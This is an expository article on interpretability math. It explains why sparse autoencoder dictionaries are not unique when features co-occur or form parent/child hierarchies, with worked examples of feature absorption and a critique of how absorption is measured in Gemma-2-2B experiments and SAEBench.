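# Non-uniqueness of sparse dictionaries when features are correlated or hierarchical

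## Sparse dictionaries and what it would mean for one to be unique

A neural network processes its input in layers, and the state after each layer is a list of numbers called the activation vector. In a language model, this vector may have several hundred or several thousand entries for every word of text. A single entry is a poor unit of explanation because it often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse dictionary learning instead describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction represents one recognisable property, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. The list is a *sparse dictionary*, each direction in it is an *atom*, and the weights for one activation vector, nearly all of them zero, are its *code*.

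Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, often treat such a dictionary as a list of the concepts inside a network. This is justified only if the activations determine a single dictionary. They may not when properties tend to occur together, or when one property occurs only if another does, because different dictionaries can then reproduce the same activations equally well with about as few non-zero weights.

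### Activations as sparse sums of directions

The model is $x \approx Dz$, where $x$ is an activation vector with $N$ entries, $D$ is the matrix whose $K$ columns are the atoms, and $z$ is the code. It assumes that a property of the input, called a *feature*, corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the contributions of several features add up.

Usually $K$ is much larger than $N$, because the network seems to represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of $N$ dimensions has only $N$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some features have to overlap, and a reading along one direction picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why this overlap is tolerable when few features are active at once. Its smallest case stores two features in a single dimension. As the two become rarer, a readout that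 cuts off negative values recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

Without sparsity, we would learn almost nothing from the equation. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) fit 4,096 atoms to the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. If all 4,096 weights could be non-zero, each activation vector would have infinitely many exact codes, so they allow only 40 non-zero weights. Dictionaries for larger models have up to millions of atoms. Shi and colleagues list one with 16 million for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were in use. The experimenter chooses the number of atoms. The Gemma Scope team, which released a public collection of more than 400 such dictionaries, warned that a dictionary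 with 30 million atoms would not establish that there are 30 million features.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding a dictionary is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to compress activations into sparse codes and rebuild them:

$$z = \sigma\big(W(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. Each row of $W$ computes a score for the activation, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder. The columns of $D$ are the atoms, and $b$ is a constant offset. A *latent* is one unit of the SAE, made up of an atom and the rule that determines when and how strongly it fires. Training fits $W$ separately from $D$, so a latent can have the right direction and still fire on the wrong inputs.

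Training has to trade accuracy against sparsity, and there are two common measures of sparsity. L0 counts the non-zero weights in a code and L1 adds up their absolute values, so the code (3, 0, 0, 4) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 7. L0 is closer to what people mean by "a few atoms", but it changes in jumps, which gradient-based training cannot follow. The original recipe therefore uses L1 and minimises, on average over the activations,

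$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1, \qquad z \ge 0, \quad \|d_j\|_2 = 1,$$

where $d_j$ is the $j$-th atom and $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, points out why the atoms need a fixed length. Otherwise training could double every atom and halve every weight, which leaves the reconstruction as it was and cuts the penalty in half.

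An L1 penalty also distorts the weights. If an activation is exactly $a$ times one atom, the loss for a weight $z$ is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. The SAE therefore underestimates the feature's weight even when it has found the right direction. The TopK variant avoids this by training on reconstruction error alone. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero.

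The choice matters for uniqueness. Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well and neither ever needs more than $k$ active latents. The TopK loss is then the same for both. An L1 loss separates them if their weights add up to different totals, but nothing guarantees that the cheaper dictionary is the one with the *true features*, meaning the directions and firing patterns from which the data arose. (In synthetic data the experimenter knows these. In a real network their existence is an assumption.)

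### When two dictionaries count as the same

Some differences between dictionaries don't matter. One is the order of the columns, which the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists among the unavoidable ambiguities. Another is the length of the atoms, since an atom three times as long, with weights a third as large, describes the same thing. Fixing the atoms at length 1 leaves only their signs open, and requiring non-negative weights settles the signs too. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) so states one of its recovery results up to permutation and positive scaling. From here on, "unique" means unique up to reordering and rescaling of the atoms.

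Any further difference has substance, and algebra alone permits a great deal of it. For any invertible $K \times K$ matrix $M$,

$$Dz = (DM)(M^{-1}z),$$

so one can mix the atoms in any proportion and adjust the codes to compensate. This is why an ordinary linear autoencoder, with fewer latents than dimensions and no sparsity, recovers only the subspace in which the data lie and no particular directions within it, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, recall. Sparsity is supposed to break the tie, since for most choices of $M$ the new code $M^{-1}z$ is full of non-zero entries. The hope fails wherever some mixture of atoms leaves the codes as sparse as they were.

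### Three claims that share one word

Papers use "unique" and "identifiable" for claims that need separate answers.

One claim is that, for a fixed dictionary, a given $x$ has only one sparse code. This can fail when, for example, three atoms in a plane point east, north and north-east. A step east plus an equal step north ends at the same point as a single longer step north-east, so that point has two codes, both with at most two non-zero weights. The classical condition for uniqueness uses the *spark* of a dictionary, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, which is 3 here. *Improved Sparsity Thresholds Through Dictionary Splitting* (2009) reviews the rule that a code is the sparsest one possible, and the only one that sparse, if it has fewer non-zero weights than half the spark. If two different codes with at most $k$ non-zero weights gave the same $x$, their difference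 would combine at most $2k$ atoms into zero, which is impossible when the spark is above $2k$.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible in general. An easily computed lower bound is $1 + 1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between two atoms, but it is too weak for a typical SAE. Among 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine of about 0.03 or more, so the bound can guarantee unique codes only up to 15 active atoms, whereas Nelson and colleagues use 40. Codes with 40 active atoms may still be unique, but this bound cannot show it.

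A different claim is that the data determine the dictionary. Here $D$ is unknown, and the question is whether another dictionary could explain the same activations with equally sparse codes. Shi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which accurate reconstruction alone cannot solve. Zhou and Klindt's theorem on sparse recovery concerns uniqueness of the code. It shows that sparse latent variables and a spark above $2k$ ensure that a classifier's internal representation has exactly one $k$-sparse explanation, given the matrix that produced it. They examine separately, by experiment, whether dictionary learning can find that matrix from activations.

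The remaining claim is that independent training runs on the same data learn the same dictionary. Nelson and colleagues define an SAE as identifiable if, with unlimited data, two runs must yield nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. This definition is useful because one can measure agreement between runs on a real model, where no one knows the true features. They regard agreement as a bare minimum, since two runs that disagree cannot both be right. It does not prove that the runs are right, because a bias in the loss could lead every run to the same wrong dictionary.

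Their work also shows that stable atoms do not ensure stable codes. They construct a dictionary in which two different pairs of atoms span the same plane, so for any SAE that uses that plane, there is another that is equally accurate but activates different latents. The example is contrived, since every atom lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace, and it proves that the problem can arise, not that trained SAEs have it. The encoder can also make codes differ when the atoms are similar. In one of their synthetic tests, the atoms of two runs matched at an average cosine of 0.935, but the sets of active latents overlapped by less than half.

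### What the data must contain

In the classical results, data determine a dictionary when two conditions hold. The atoms must be distinct enough that no small group of them can stand in for another small group, which the spark condition guarantees. The *supports*, the sets of atoms active together in a code, must also be varied enough. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) combines a spark condition with a condition on the pattern of supports, and shows that a finite number of suitable samples then fixes the dictionary, up to relabelling, scaling and noise. Sample size is therefore not the main obstacle, because more examples of the same few combinations do not make the supports more varied. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves an identifiability theorem for SAE features and notes that isolating individual features can become impossible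 when the theorem's conditions fail.

How varied the supports are depends on how features keep company, and three cases recur.

| Relation | Meaning | Everyday example | Combinations that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Present together more often than chance would produce | Rain and umbrellas | Both, either one alone, neither |
| Parent and child | The child is active only when the parent is | "Dog" (parent) and "labrador" (child) | Both, parent alone, neither |
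| Exact co-occurrence | Neither is ever active without the other | An opening and a closing bracket somewhere in a correctly punctuated text | Both, neither |

Nelson and colleagues state the demand for variety in a form that makes these cases easy to check. They call it *sufficient richness of supports*. Draw two codes independently and write $S$ and $S'$ for their supports. The assumption has a clause about sharing and a clause about separation:

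- Sharing: for every atom $i$, there is a positive probability that $S \cap S' = \{i\}$. Two activations can have this atom in common and nothing else.
- Separation: for every pair of different atoms $i$ and $j$, there is a positive probability that $S$ contains $i$, $S'$ contains $j$, and the two supports do not overlap at all.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for "dog" and one for "labrador", each firing exactly when it should. A French sentence about a labrador has the support {dog, labrador, French}, and a question about a labrador has {dog, labrador, question}. These supports share "dog" as well as "labrador", as will those of any other two sentences about labradors, so the sharing clause fails for "labrador". It can hold for "dog", since a French sentence about a poodle and a question about a labrador may share only "dog". The separation clause fails for "dog" and "labrador" as a pair,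 because every support containing "labrador" also contains "dog" and so overlaps with every other support containing "dog".

So both clauses fail, even though the paper's gloss on them is only that "no two atoms can always co-occur". Dogs and labradors do not always co-occur, as there are plenty of other dogs, but one-way dependence is enough to break the formal condition. Exact co-occurrence breaks it for both features. Correlation need not break it, provided that each feature also appears without the other, in sufficiently varied combinations with other features. The clauses require only positive probability, so in theory they could hold even if the labrador feature appeared without the dog feature only very rarely. It is doubtful how much such rare exceptions would help a real SAE, with finite data and imperfect reconstruction.

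The geometry explains why the sharing clause is needed. Each support spans a subspace, and if the atoms are distinct enough, the subspaces of two supports that share a single atom intersect in the line along that atom. This is how "dog" can be identified from the data. The subspaces of two supports about labradors intersect in the plane through "dog" and "labrador", and the supports do not determine which line in that plane, other than the "dog" line, is the "labrador" direction. A condition on the atoms alone cannot fix this. In one proof, Wang and colleagues infer a unique dictionary directly from the spark condition, but that step fails with a strict parent and child.

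Besides richness, Nelson and colleagues' theorem assumes low reconstruction error, nearly perpendicular atoms within observed combinations, and weights that vary freely within each support. They had to strengthen the last assumption after acceptance, when a computer-checked version of the proof exposed a gap. Richness applies to the codes of the trained SAEs, not to the true features. An SAE that represents "dog" and "labrador" faithfully violates it, but an SAE with feature absorption can satisfy it. In feature absorption, the "dog" latent doesn't fire on labradors because the "labrador" latent already includes the "dog" direction. The theorem may therefore guarantee the uniqueness of a dictionary that nobody would have chosen as the true one.

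Two questions remain open for a child feature. The first is how many choices of atom fit the data equally well at the same sparsity. The second is whether the loss, the structure of the concepts, or the way the network uses its activations could provide a principled reason to prefer one of them as the right choice.

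## A parent and a child feature: many dictionaries for the same data

Two features are enough to produce the ambiguity. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular unit vectors. The parent feature, "dog", adds $a$ to the activation vector, and the child feature, "labrador", adds $b$. An active feature always has weight 1, and the child is active only when the parent is, so the network produces only three activations: $0$, $a$ and $a+b$. The parent is active on a quarter of all inputs, and the child is active on a fifth of those. These probabilities match the toy model that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use to study feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

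| Input | Activation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No dog | $0$ | 0.75 |
| A dog of another breed | $a$ | 0.20 |
| A labrador | $a+b$ | 0.05 |

The direction $b$ never occurs by itself. It represents what is specific to labradors, beyond what they share with all dogs, and an observer who sees only the activations has to infer it from the difference between the last two rows.

### Two exact dictionaries

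One dictionary consists of the true directions, $\{a, b\}$. Its code is (1, 0) for a breed other than labrador and (1, 1) for a labrador. The expected L0 is $0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$. Every nonzero weight is 1, so the expected L1 is also 0.30.

The other dictionary is $\{a, (a+b)/\sqrt2\}$. Its second atom points in the direction of a labrador's activation, so the code for a labrador is $(0, \sqrt2)$. The "dog" latent is inactive on labradors, which is full feature absorption. The reconstruction is again exact, but the expected L0 is now 0.25, and the expected L1 is $0.20 + 0.05\sqrt2 \approx 0.271$.

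The absorbed dictionary is therefore slightly better on both measures of sparsity. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) train SAEs that keep between 32 and 128 latents active. An L0 difference of 0.05 is at most 0.16% of that, so anyone comparing two such dictionaries by average L0 would miss it. The reductions add up over many pairs. In a dictionary made entirely of pairs like this one, absorption would cut L0 by a sixth and L1 by about a tenth.

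The reduction in L1 is geometric. A unit step along $a$ followed by a unit step along $b$ covers a distance of 2, while the straight line to the same point has length $\sqrt2$. When all atoms have length 1, the weights of an exact code must add up to at least the length of the activation, and they reach that minimum if a single atom points in the activation's direction. Dorrell likewise notes that if a data point activates two different atoms and the dictionary has spare atoms, one aligned with the data point can represent it with a lower L1 penalty.

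The absorbed atom isn't obviously a mistake, since "labrador, dog included" is as sensible a concept as "what makes a labrador different from other dogs". The first dictionary is the true one here only because the example was built from $a$ and $b$.

### The dictionaries in between

Between these two lies a continuous family. For any number $t$,

$$z_p\,a + z_c\,b = (z_p - t z_c)\,a + z_c\,(b + t a),$$

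where $z_p$ and $z_c$ are the weights of the parent and the child. The right-hand side moves a portion $t$ of the parent's direction into the child's atom and takes the same amount off the parent's weight, so the two changes cancel. The new atom $b + ta$ has length $\sqrt{1+t^2}$. Scaling it back to length 1 multiplies its weight by the same factor, and the code for a labrador becomes $(1-t,\ \sqrt{1+t^2})$. The code for other breeds stays at (1, 0).

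The mixing parameter $t$ is 0 for the true pair and 1 for full absorption. In between, both weights on a labrador are positive, so L0 does not change at all. L1 on a labrador is

$$(1-t) + \sqrt{1+t^2},$$

whose slope, $-1 + t/\sqrt{1+t^2}$, is negative for every $t$. It therefore falls steadily from 2 to $\sqrt2$.

| $t$ | Angle between the two atoms | Code for a labrador | Expected L0 | Expected L1 |
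|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | (1, 1) | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 0.25 | 76° | (0.75, 1.03) | 0.30 | 0.289 |
| 0.5 | 63° | (0.5, 1.12) | 0.30 | 0.281 |
| 0.75 | 53° | (0.25, 1.25) | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 45° | (0, 1.41) | 0.25 | 0.271 |

An ordinary SAE can implement every row with an encoder that scores the parent as $a - tb$ and the child as $\sqrt{1+t^2}\,b$, and sets negative scores to zero. On a labrador the parent's score is $1-t$, as required, and on another breed it is 1. Chanin and colleagues use this construction to prove that absorption lowers L1 while keeping the reconstruction exact. Their proof leaves the child's atom at its full length $\sqrt{1+t^2}$, so L1 on a labrador is $2-t$ and full absorption saves 1 per labrador. With atoms of length 1, it saves 0.59. L1 falls as $t$ rises under either convention.

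Which of these dictionaries training favours depends on the loss. If $k$ is large enough for both latents to be active, the TopK loss is the same for the true pair, at $t = 0$, as for every other $t$ below 1. At $t = 1$, representing a labrador takes only one latent, which leaves one of the $k$ places for another feature and can reduce the reconstruction error elsewhere. An L1 penalty falls steadily as $t$ rises to 1, and reconstruction gets no worse, so gradient descent can move towards $t = 1$ even if the penalty falls only slightly, and trained SAEs do show absorption.

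The usual way to inspect a latent is to read the inputs on which it fires. This would not reveal $t$ either, because both latents fire on exactly the same inputs as the true features as long as $t$ is below 1. At $t = 0.9$ the "dog" latent still fires on labradors, but at a tenth of its strength on other dogs. At $t = 1$ it no longer fires on labradors, which are a fifth of all dogs.

A parent with several children allows more dictionaries, because each child has its own mixing parameter. If the children are ten breeds that never occur together, each of the ten parameters can independently take any value from 0 to 1, so one breed's atom can be fully absorbed while another's remains pure.

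### How the range of the weights limits the family

So far all weights have been 1. The identity holds for any weights, but SAE codes cannot have negative entries, and the parent's new weight $z_p - t z_c$ can drop below zero. Reconstruction is therefore exact only if $t$ is at most the smallest ratio $z_p/z_c$ when the child is active. In the worked example this ratio is always 1, so the family ends at $t = 1$.

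Suppose instead that the child's weight can reach twice the parent's. An activation $a + 2b$ then occurs, and at $t = 0.75$ the parent's weight would have to be $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. The limit is now $t = 0.5$. If the child's weight can exceed the parent's by any factor, however large, the limit falls to 0 and rules out every degree of absorption. (A finite sample never quite gets there, because the smallest ratio in it is still above zero.)

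This limit applies to exact reconstruction, and a trained SAE can violate it with little error. In one of their simulations, Chanin and colleagues let the parent's weight vary around 1. When both true weights were 1, the trained SAE's codes were 0.22 for the parent and 1.27 for the child, which fits $t \approx 0.78$. When the parent's weight was 0.75, just below the minimum that this $t$ allows, the parent's latent was inactive. On these figures, the SAE then overstated the parent's contribution by only about 0.025.

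Negative values of $t$ are harder to exclude. With $t = -1$ the identity reads

$$a + b = 2a + (b - a).$$

The child's atom now points towards "labrador" and away from "dog", and the parent's latent fires twice as strongly on labradors to compensate. Making $t$ more negative only increases $z_p - t z_c$, so it never falls below zero, whatever range the weights have. The parent's latent still fires on every dog and the child's on every labrador, so the firing patterns and L0 are the same as for the true pair.

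In their treatment of nested features, Peng and colleagues allow the child's weight to be larger than the parent's and conclude that only the negative half of the family remains, which is correct if the ratio has no upper limit. (Their formula has the opposite sign, so their $\lambda \ge 0$ corresponds to $t \le 0$ here.) They accept that the directions are not strictly unique, but point out that each feature is active on the same inputs in all the alternatives. That is good enough for someone who uses latents as detectors, but less reassuring for someone who wants to change a network's behaviour by adding the "labrador" atom to its activation, since adding $b - a$ would also remove some "dog".

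An L1 penalty does distinguish between negative values of $t$. At $t = -1$, the L1 penalty on a labrador is $2 + \sqrt2 \approx 3.41$, compared with 2 for the true pair. If the weights vary so freely that only $t \le 0$ is possible, the true pair therefore has the lowest L1 penalty in the family. With the fixed weights of the worked example, full absorption has the lowest penalty instead.

### The edge of the data

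The importance of the weights' range is easiest to see in the plane of $a$ and $b$. The non-negative combinations of two atoms fill a wedge with one atom along each side. (With more atoms and dimensions, the shape is a cone.) The two atoms reconstruct the data exactly if all the data lie inside the wedge.

In the worked example, the non-zero data lie in two directions, at 0° along $a$ and at 45° along $a+b$. If one atom is $a$, the other can point anywhere from 45° up to, but not including, 180°, because the wedge between them then contains all the data. Full absorption puts the second atom at 45°, the true pair puts it at 90° along $b$, and negative values of $t$ move it from 90° towards 180°.

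The narrowest wedge also has the lowest L1 penalty. If one wedge lies inside another, each of its atoms is a non-negative combination of the wider wedge's atoms, with weights that add up to at least 1 by the straight-line argument. Rewriting a code in terms of the wider pair therefore cannot lower its penalty. With two atoms, non-negative codes and exact reconstruction, minimizing the L1 penalty selects the directions on the edge of the data. For $b$ to be on that edge, the data must come arbitrarily close to $b$, so the child must be able to dominate the parent or occur alone.

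The parent's direction is fixed for a different reason. An atom slightly below 0° would still leave all the data inside the wedge, but if neither atom pointed directly at the labradors, every dog would need two atoms and the expected L0 would rise from 0.30 to 0.50. The increase comes from the dogs of other breeds, whose activation is exactly $a$. If every dog in the data belonged to a breed with its own child feature, no activation would point along $a$, and this argument for the parent's direction would also fail.

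Dorrell borrows the term *separable* from Donoho and Stodden for data in which each feature is active alone at least once. With two features, separability puts both true directions on the edge. Two strongly correlated features can still be separable, because each needs to be active alone only once. A parent and a child feature cannot be, because the child is never active without the parent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) finds a similar dependence on extremes in a related problem, where non-negative neurons encode several sources using as little energy as possible. In two experiments, removing a single extreme data point changed the best solution from one source per neuron to neurons that mix sources. The range of the data also predicted the outcome better than measures of statistical independence did.

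A single exception has much less influence on an SAE trained to minimise an average loss. Suppose the child also occurs alone with a small probability $q$. If its atom contains a portion $t$ of the parent's direction, reconstructing $b$ exactly would require a negative weight on $a$. The best non-negative code leaves a squared error of $t^2/(1+t^2)$, or roughly $t^2$ when $t$ is small. The L1 saving on ordinary labradors is roughly proportional to $t$ itself, so for small enough $t$ it always outweighs the error. With the parent's atom held at $a$ and a price $\lambda$ on L1, the balance is between a saving of $0.05\lambda t$ and an expected error of $q t^2$, and the best value is

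$$t \approx \frac{0.05\,\lambda}{2q}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$ this gives about 0.25, even though one labrador in six now occurs without the dog feature. Such exceptions would identify $b$ under exact reconstruction, but the minimum of the L1 loss still has some absorption, which decreases in proportion to how common the exceptions are.

The wedge simplifies real dictionaries. They have more atoms than dimensions, so non-negative combinations of their atoms may fill the whole space, which then has no outer edge. The wedge describes the plane of one parent and one child, assuming that other latents do not interfere there. Chanin and colleagues ensure this in their proof by making all features perpendicular.

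### Features that always occur together

When two features always occur together, a sparse dictionary need not contain the direction $a$ either. Let $a$ and $b$ now stand for the opening and the closing bracket, and suppose first that their weights are always equal. Every non-zero activation is then a multiple of $a+b$. The single atom $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs all of them with one non-zero weight, while the true pair needs two.

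The data would be identical if the network had only one "brackets" feature, or if it had two quite different features whose sum pointed in the same direction. Better training could not recover $a$ and $b$, nor could any other criterion based only on these activations. Peng and colleagues therefore assume in their main recovery theorem that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. They illustrate the problem with a person whose window always shows a tree beside a sidewalk. One invented word, "sidewalktree", describes this view more briefly than two words would. It becomes awkward only when a tree appears alone, because the description then needs a second word for "no sidewalk".

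It is debatable whether $a$ and $b$ are the true features in such a case. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) studies data in which every activation combines one feature from each of two sets, such as a colour and a shape. The post acknowledges that when the two weights are always equal, the combinations are probably a more natural basis than the features used to generate the data.

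The data contain more information about the features when their weights vary separately, because the activations then spread out over the plane. If the ratio of the two weights takes every value from near zero to very large, the edges of the data are $a$ and $b$. Among exact dictionaries with two atoms, an L1 penalty would then select the true pair. An L0 penalty would not, because every activation also needs two non-zero weights with any pair of atoms that spans a wider wedge. If each weight is at most twice the other, the edges lie along $2a+b$ and $a+2b$, and L1 selects these two mixtures.

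Adding an atom makes the non-uniqueness worse. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argues that an L1 penalty encourages atoms for common combinations of features. A single atom can represent such a combination only while the features' weights stay in roughly fixed proportions. When the proportions vary, a larger dictionary can include more atoms for different mixtures. A merged atom can lower the L1 penalty even if no activation matches it exactly. With $a$ and $b$ alone, the code for $3a+2b$ has an L1 norm of 5. Adding $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ to the dictionary lets the code use that atom for $2a+2b$ and $a$ for the remainder, which lowers the L1 norm to $2\sqrt2 + 1 \approx 3.83$ with the same number of non-zero weights.

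## Feature absorption in toy models and language models

An absorbed dictionary has a lower L1 penalty than the true one, but this does not mean that training will produce it or that it occurs in real networks. Chanin and colleagues tested both points in work first posted in 2024 and presented at NeurIPS in 2025.

### The toy experiment

Chanin and colleagues built activations from four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was active on 25% of samples and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each, always with weight 1. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million samples, using an L1 penalty. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered each one in its own latent.

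They then made a single change, allowing feature 1 to fire only when feature 0 did, while it still fired on 5% of all samples. Features 0 and 1 now match "dog" and "labrador" in the worked example, and features 2 and 3 are unrelated to them. The SAE still recovered features 2 and 3 perfectly, but it absorbed feature 0 into the latent for feature 1. Lack of data or lack of room can't explain this, since there was one latent per feature and the feature directions did not overlap.

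The encoder and the decoder change in different places:

| Latent | Inputs on which the encoder makes it fire | Direction that the decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | Dogs other than labradors | $a$ (correct) |
| "Labrador" | Labradors (correct) | $a+b$ |

The parent latent has the right atom but fires on the wrong inputs. The child latent's atom is wrong, although it fires on the right inputs. Checking only the parent's atom, or only the inputs on which the child fires, would not reveal either error.

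At full absorption the parent's encoder row is $a-b$, which gives 0 on a labrador. This row can differ from the parent's atom because the encoder and decoder have separate weights. If the encoder used the atoms $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ as its rows, the "dog" latent would score 1 on a labrador and the "labrador" latent would score 0.71 on a poodle, so both latents would fire on both breeds. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder might help detect absorption, or even recover the hierarchy, but they caution that such mismatches may have other causes.

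The effect is weaker but still present when the hierarchy is less strict. In another run, 5% of feature 1's occurrences came without feature 0. When both features were present, the SAE gave the parent a weight of 0.67 and the child 1.05, which corresponds to $t \approx 0.33$ in the worked example. An atom with that much of the parent mixed in should get a weight of about 0.95 when the child occurs alone, and the SAE produced that weight. In those cases, the reconstruction misses about a tenth of the child's squared length.

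Absorption also appeared without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps a fixed average number of latents active across a batch of inputs, on data with 12 features. The parent was active on 40% of inputs, the child was active on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features was active on 15% of all inputs. An average of 2.14 features were therefore active per input, slightly more than the SAE's average limit of two latents. Full absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.9, which is within the limit. The experiment shows that a tight limit on L0 can produce absorption, but not how much would remain under a looser limit.

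### The first-letter test

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues chose a concept that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. "Starts with S" is the parent, and a feature for the word "short" is a child, because "short" always starts with S. Their main subject was Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with the Gemma Scope SAEs that have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The test works on single tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads as units, and goes as follows:

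1. They prompt the model with a few solved examples, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, followed by a new word such as "dog". They record the activation vector at the new word.
2. Using 80% of the words, they train a *linear probe* for each letter. This is a logistic regression that predicts from the activation vector whether the word starts with that letter, and its weights define a direction for the concept. The other 20% of the words are for testing.
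3. They look for the SAE's main latents for the letter by training further probes that may use only $k$ latents. If one more latent raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, it joins the main latents. (F1 combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases on which the latent fires.)
4. They collect the test words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
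5. For each of these words, they estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if they set each active latent to zero. They measure this preference as the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25.
6. They count the word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds that of the runner-up by at least 1.0 and its atom has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe direction. The *absorption rate* is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

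Step 3 excludes ordinary feature splitting from the count. For example, one SAE had one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l. Together they cover the whole concept, and both are easy to understand. Chanin and colleagues regard such a split as harmless.

The word "short" is their clearest case of absorption. In an SAE on layer 3 with an average L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but latent 1085 does, as well as on variants such as "SHORT". The atom for latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of that for latent 6510, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting latent 1085 to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This effect disappeared when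 the researchers removed the probe direction from the atom before zeroing the latent, which shows that the model relied on the absorbed component to name the letter.

A cosine of 0.12 with the parent is consistent with complete absorption, even though the fully absorbed atom in the worked example has a cosine of 0.71. The cosine depends on the relative sizes of the child and parent. If the child's weight is eight times the parent's, the child's atom can take over the parent's entire contribution at $t = 1/8$, which gives a cosine of 0.12. A large word-specific direction can therefore completely absorb a small general one while its atom barely changes direction.

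### How the rate varies with width and sparsity

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. These included the Gemma Scope SAEs, SAEs they trained with an L1 penalty on early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs they trained on the Llama model. The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. A wider dictionary has room for more word-specific latents that can absorb the first-letter feature, and a lower L0 more strongly favors suppressing a latent that fires as often as "starts with S".

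Jakub Dvořák's blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, which has public code, reports a replication on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The mean absorption rate across SAEs with 16,000 latents was 3.2%, with rates of 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445. These rates count each word in the vocabulary once, however common it is. An SAE benefits more from devoting a latent to a common word than to a rare one, so absorption may affect a larger share of running text than of the vocabulary.

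Raising L0 doesn't solve the problem, however. The sparse SAEs in Chanin and colleagues' study tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, while the less sparse ones tended to have low precision and high recall. F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, and the best L0 also differed between letters. No SAE latent matched the linear probe. Absorption explains part of the low recall, but a latent can also miss a word when no other latent has taken its place.

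The absorption rate is probably an underestimate, as the researchers acknowledge, because it leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly and words for which several latents share the absorbed direction. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer, so zeroing a latent at the word no longer affects the answer.

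### From an experiment to a benchmark score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned the test into one of eight standard measures for comparing SAEs. They dropped the ablation step so that the measure would work at every layer, and they replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a fraction. For each word that the probe classifies correctly, let $M$ be the main latents' contribution to the reconstruction along the probe direction. Let $A$ be the contribution of all other latents that add a positive amount along it. If $M$ is less than the activation's own component in that direction, the score for the word is

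$$\frac{A}{A+M},$$

and otherwise it is zero. The *absorption score* is the average over all these words.

On the worked example this score recovers the mixing parameter. If the probe direction is $a$, the "dog" latent contributes $M = 1-t$ on a labrador. The "labrador" latent has weight $\sqrt{1+t^2}$ and a cosine of $t/\sqrt{1+t^2}$ with $a$, so it contributes $A = t$. The score for a labrador is therefore exactly $t$, and since a fifth of all dogs are labradors, the average is $0.2t$. The original rate remains zero until the "dog" latent is completely silent:

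| $t$ | Weight of the "dog" latent on a labrador | Original absorption rate | SAEBench absorption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last row assumes that the "labrador" latent also passes the ablation test. Neither measure detects negative values of $t$, where the "labrador" atom points away from "dog", so a score of zero does not show that the SAE found the true pair.

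The SAEBench score can also be too high. Karvonen and colleagues' formula can require a minimum contribution and alignment from each absorbing latent, but their default settings turn these requirements off and let any number of latents count. Suppose the main latent has the right atom but underestimates its weight because of an L1 penalty. $M$ then falls short, and any unrelated latent with a slight positive overlap with the probe direction adds to $A$. Negative overlaps don't count, so they can't cancel the positive ones. Even a low score may be partly due to these overlaps rather than to a parent and its children.

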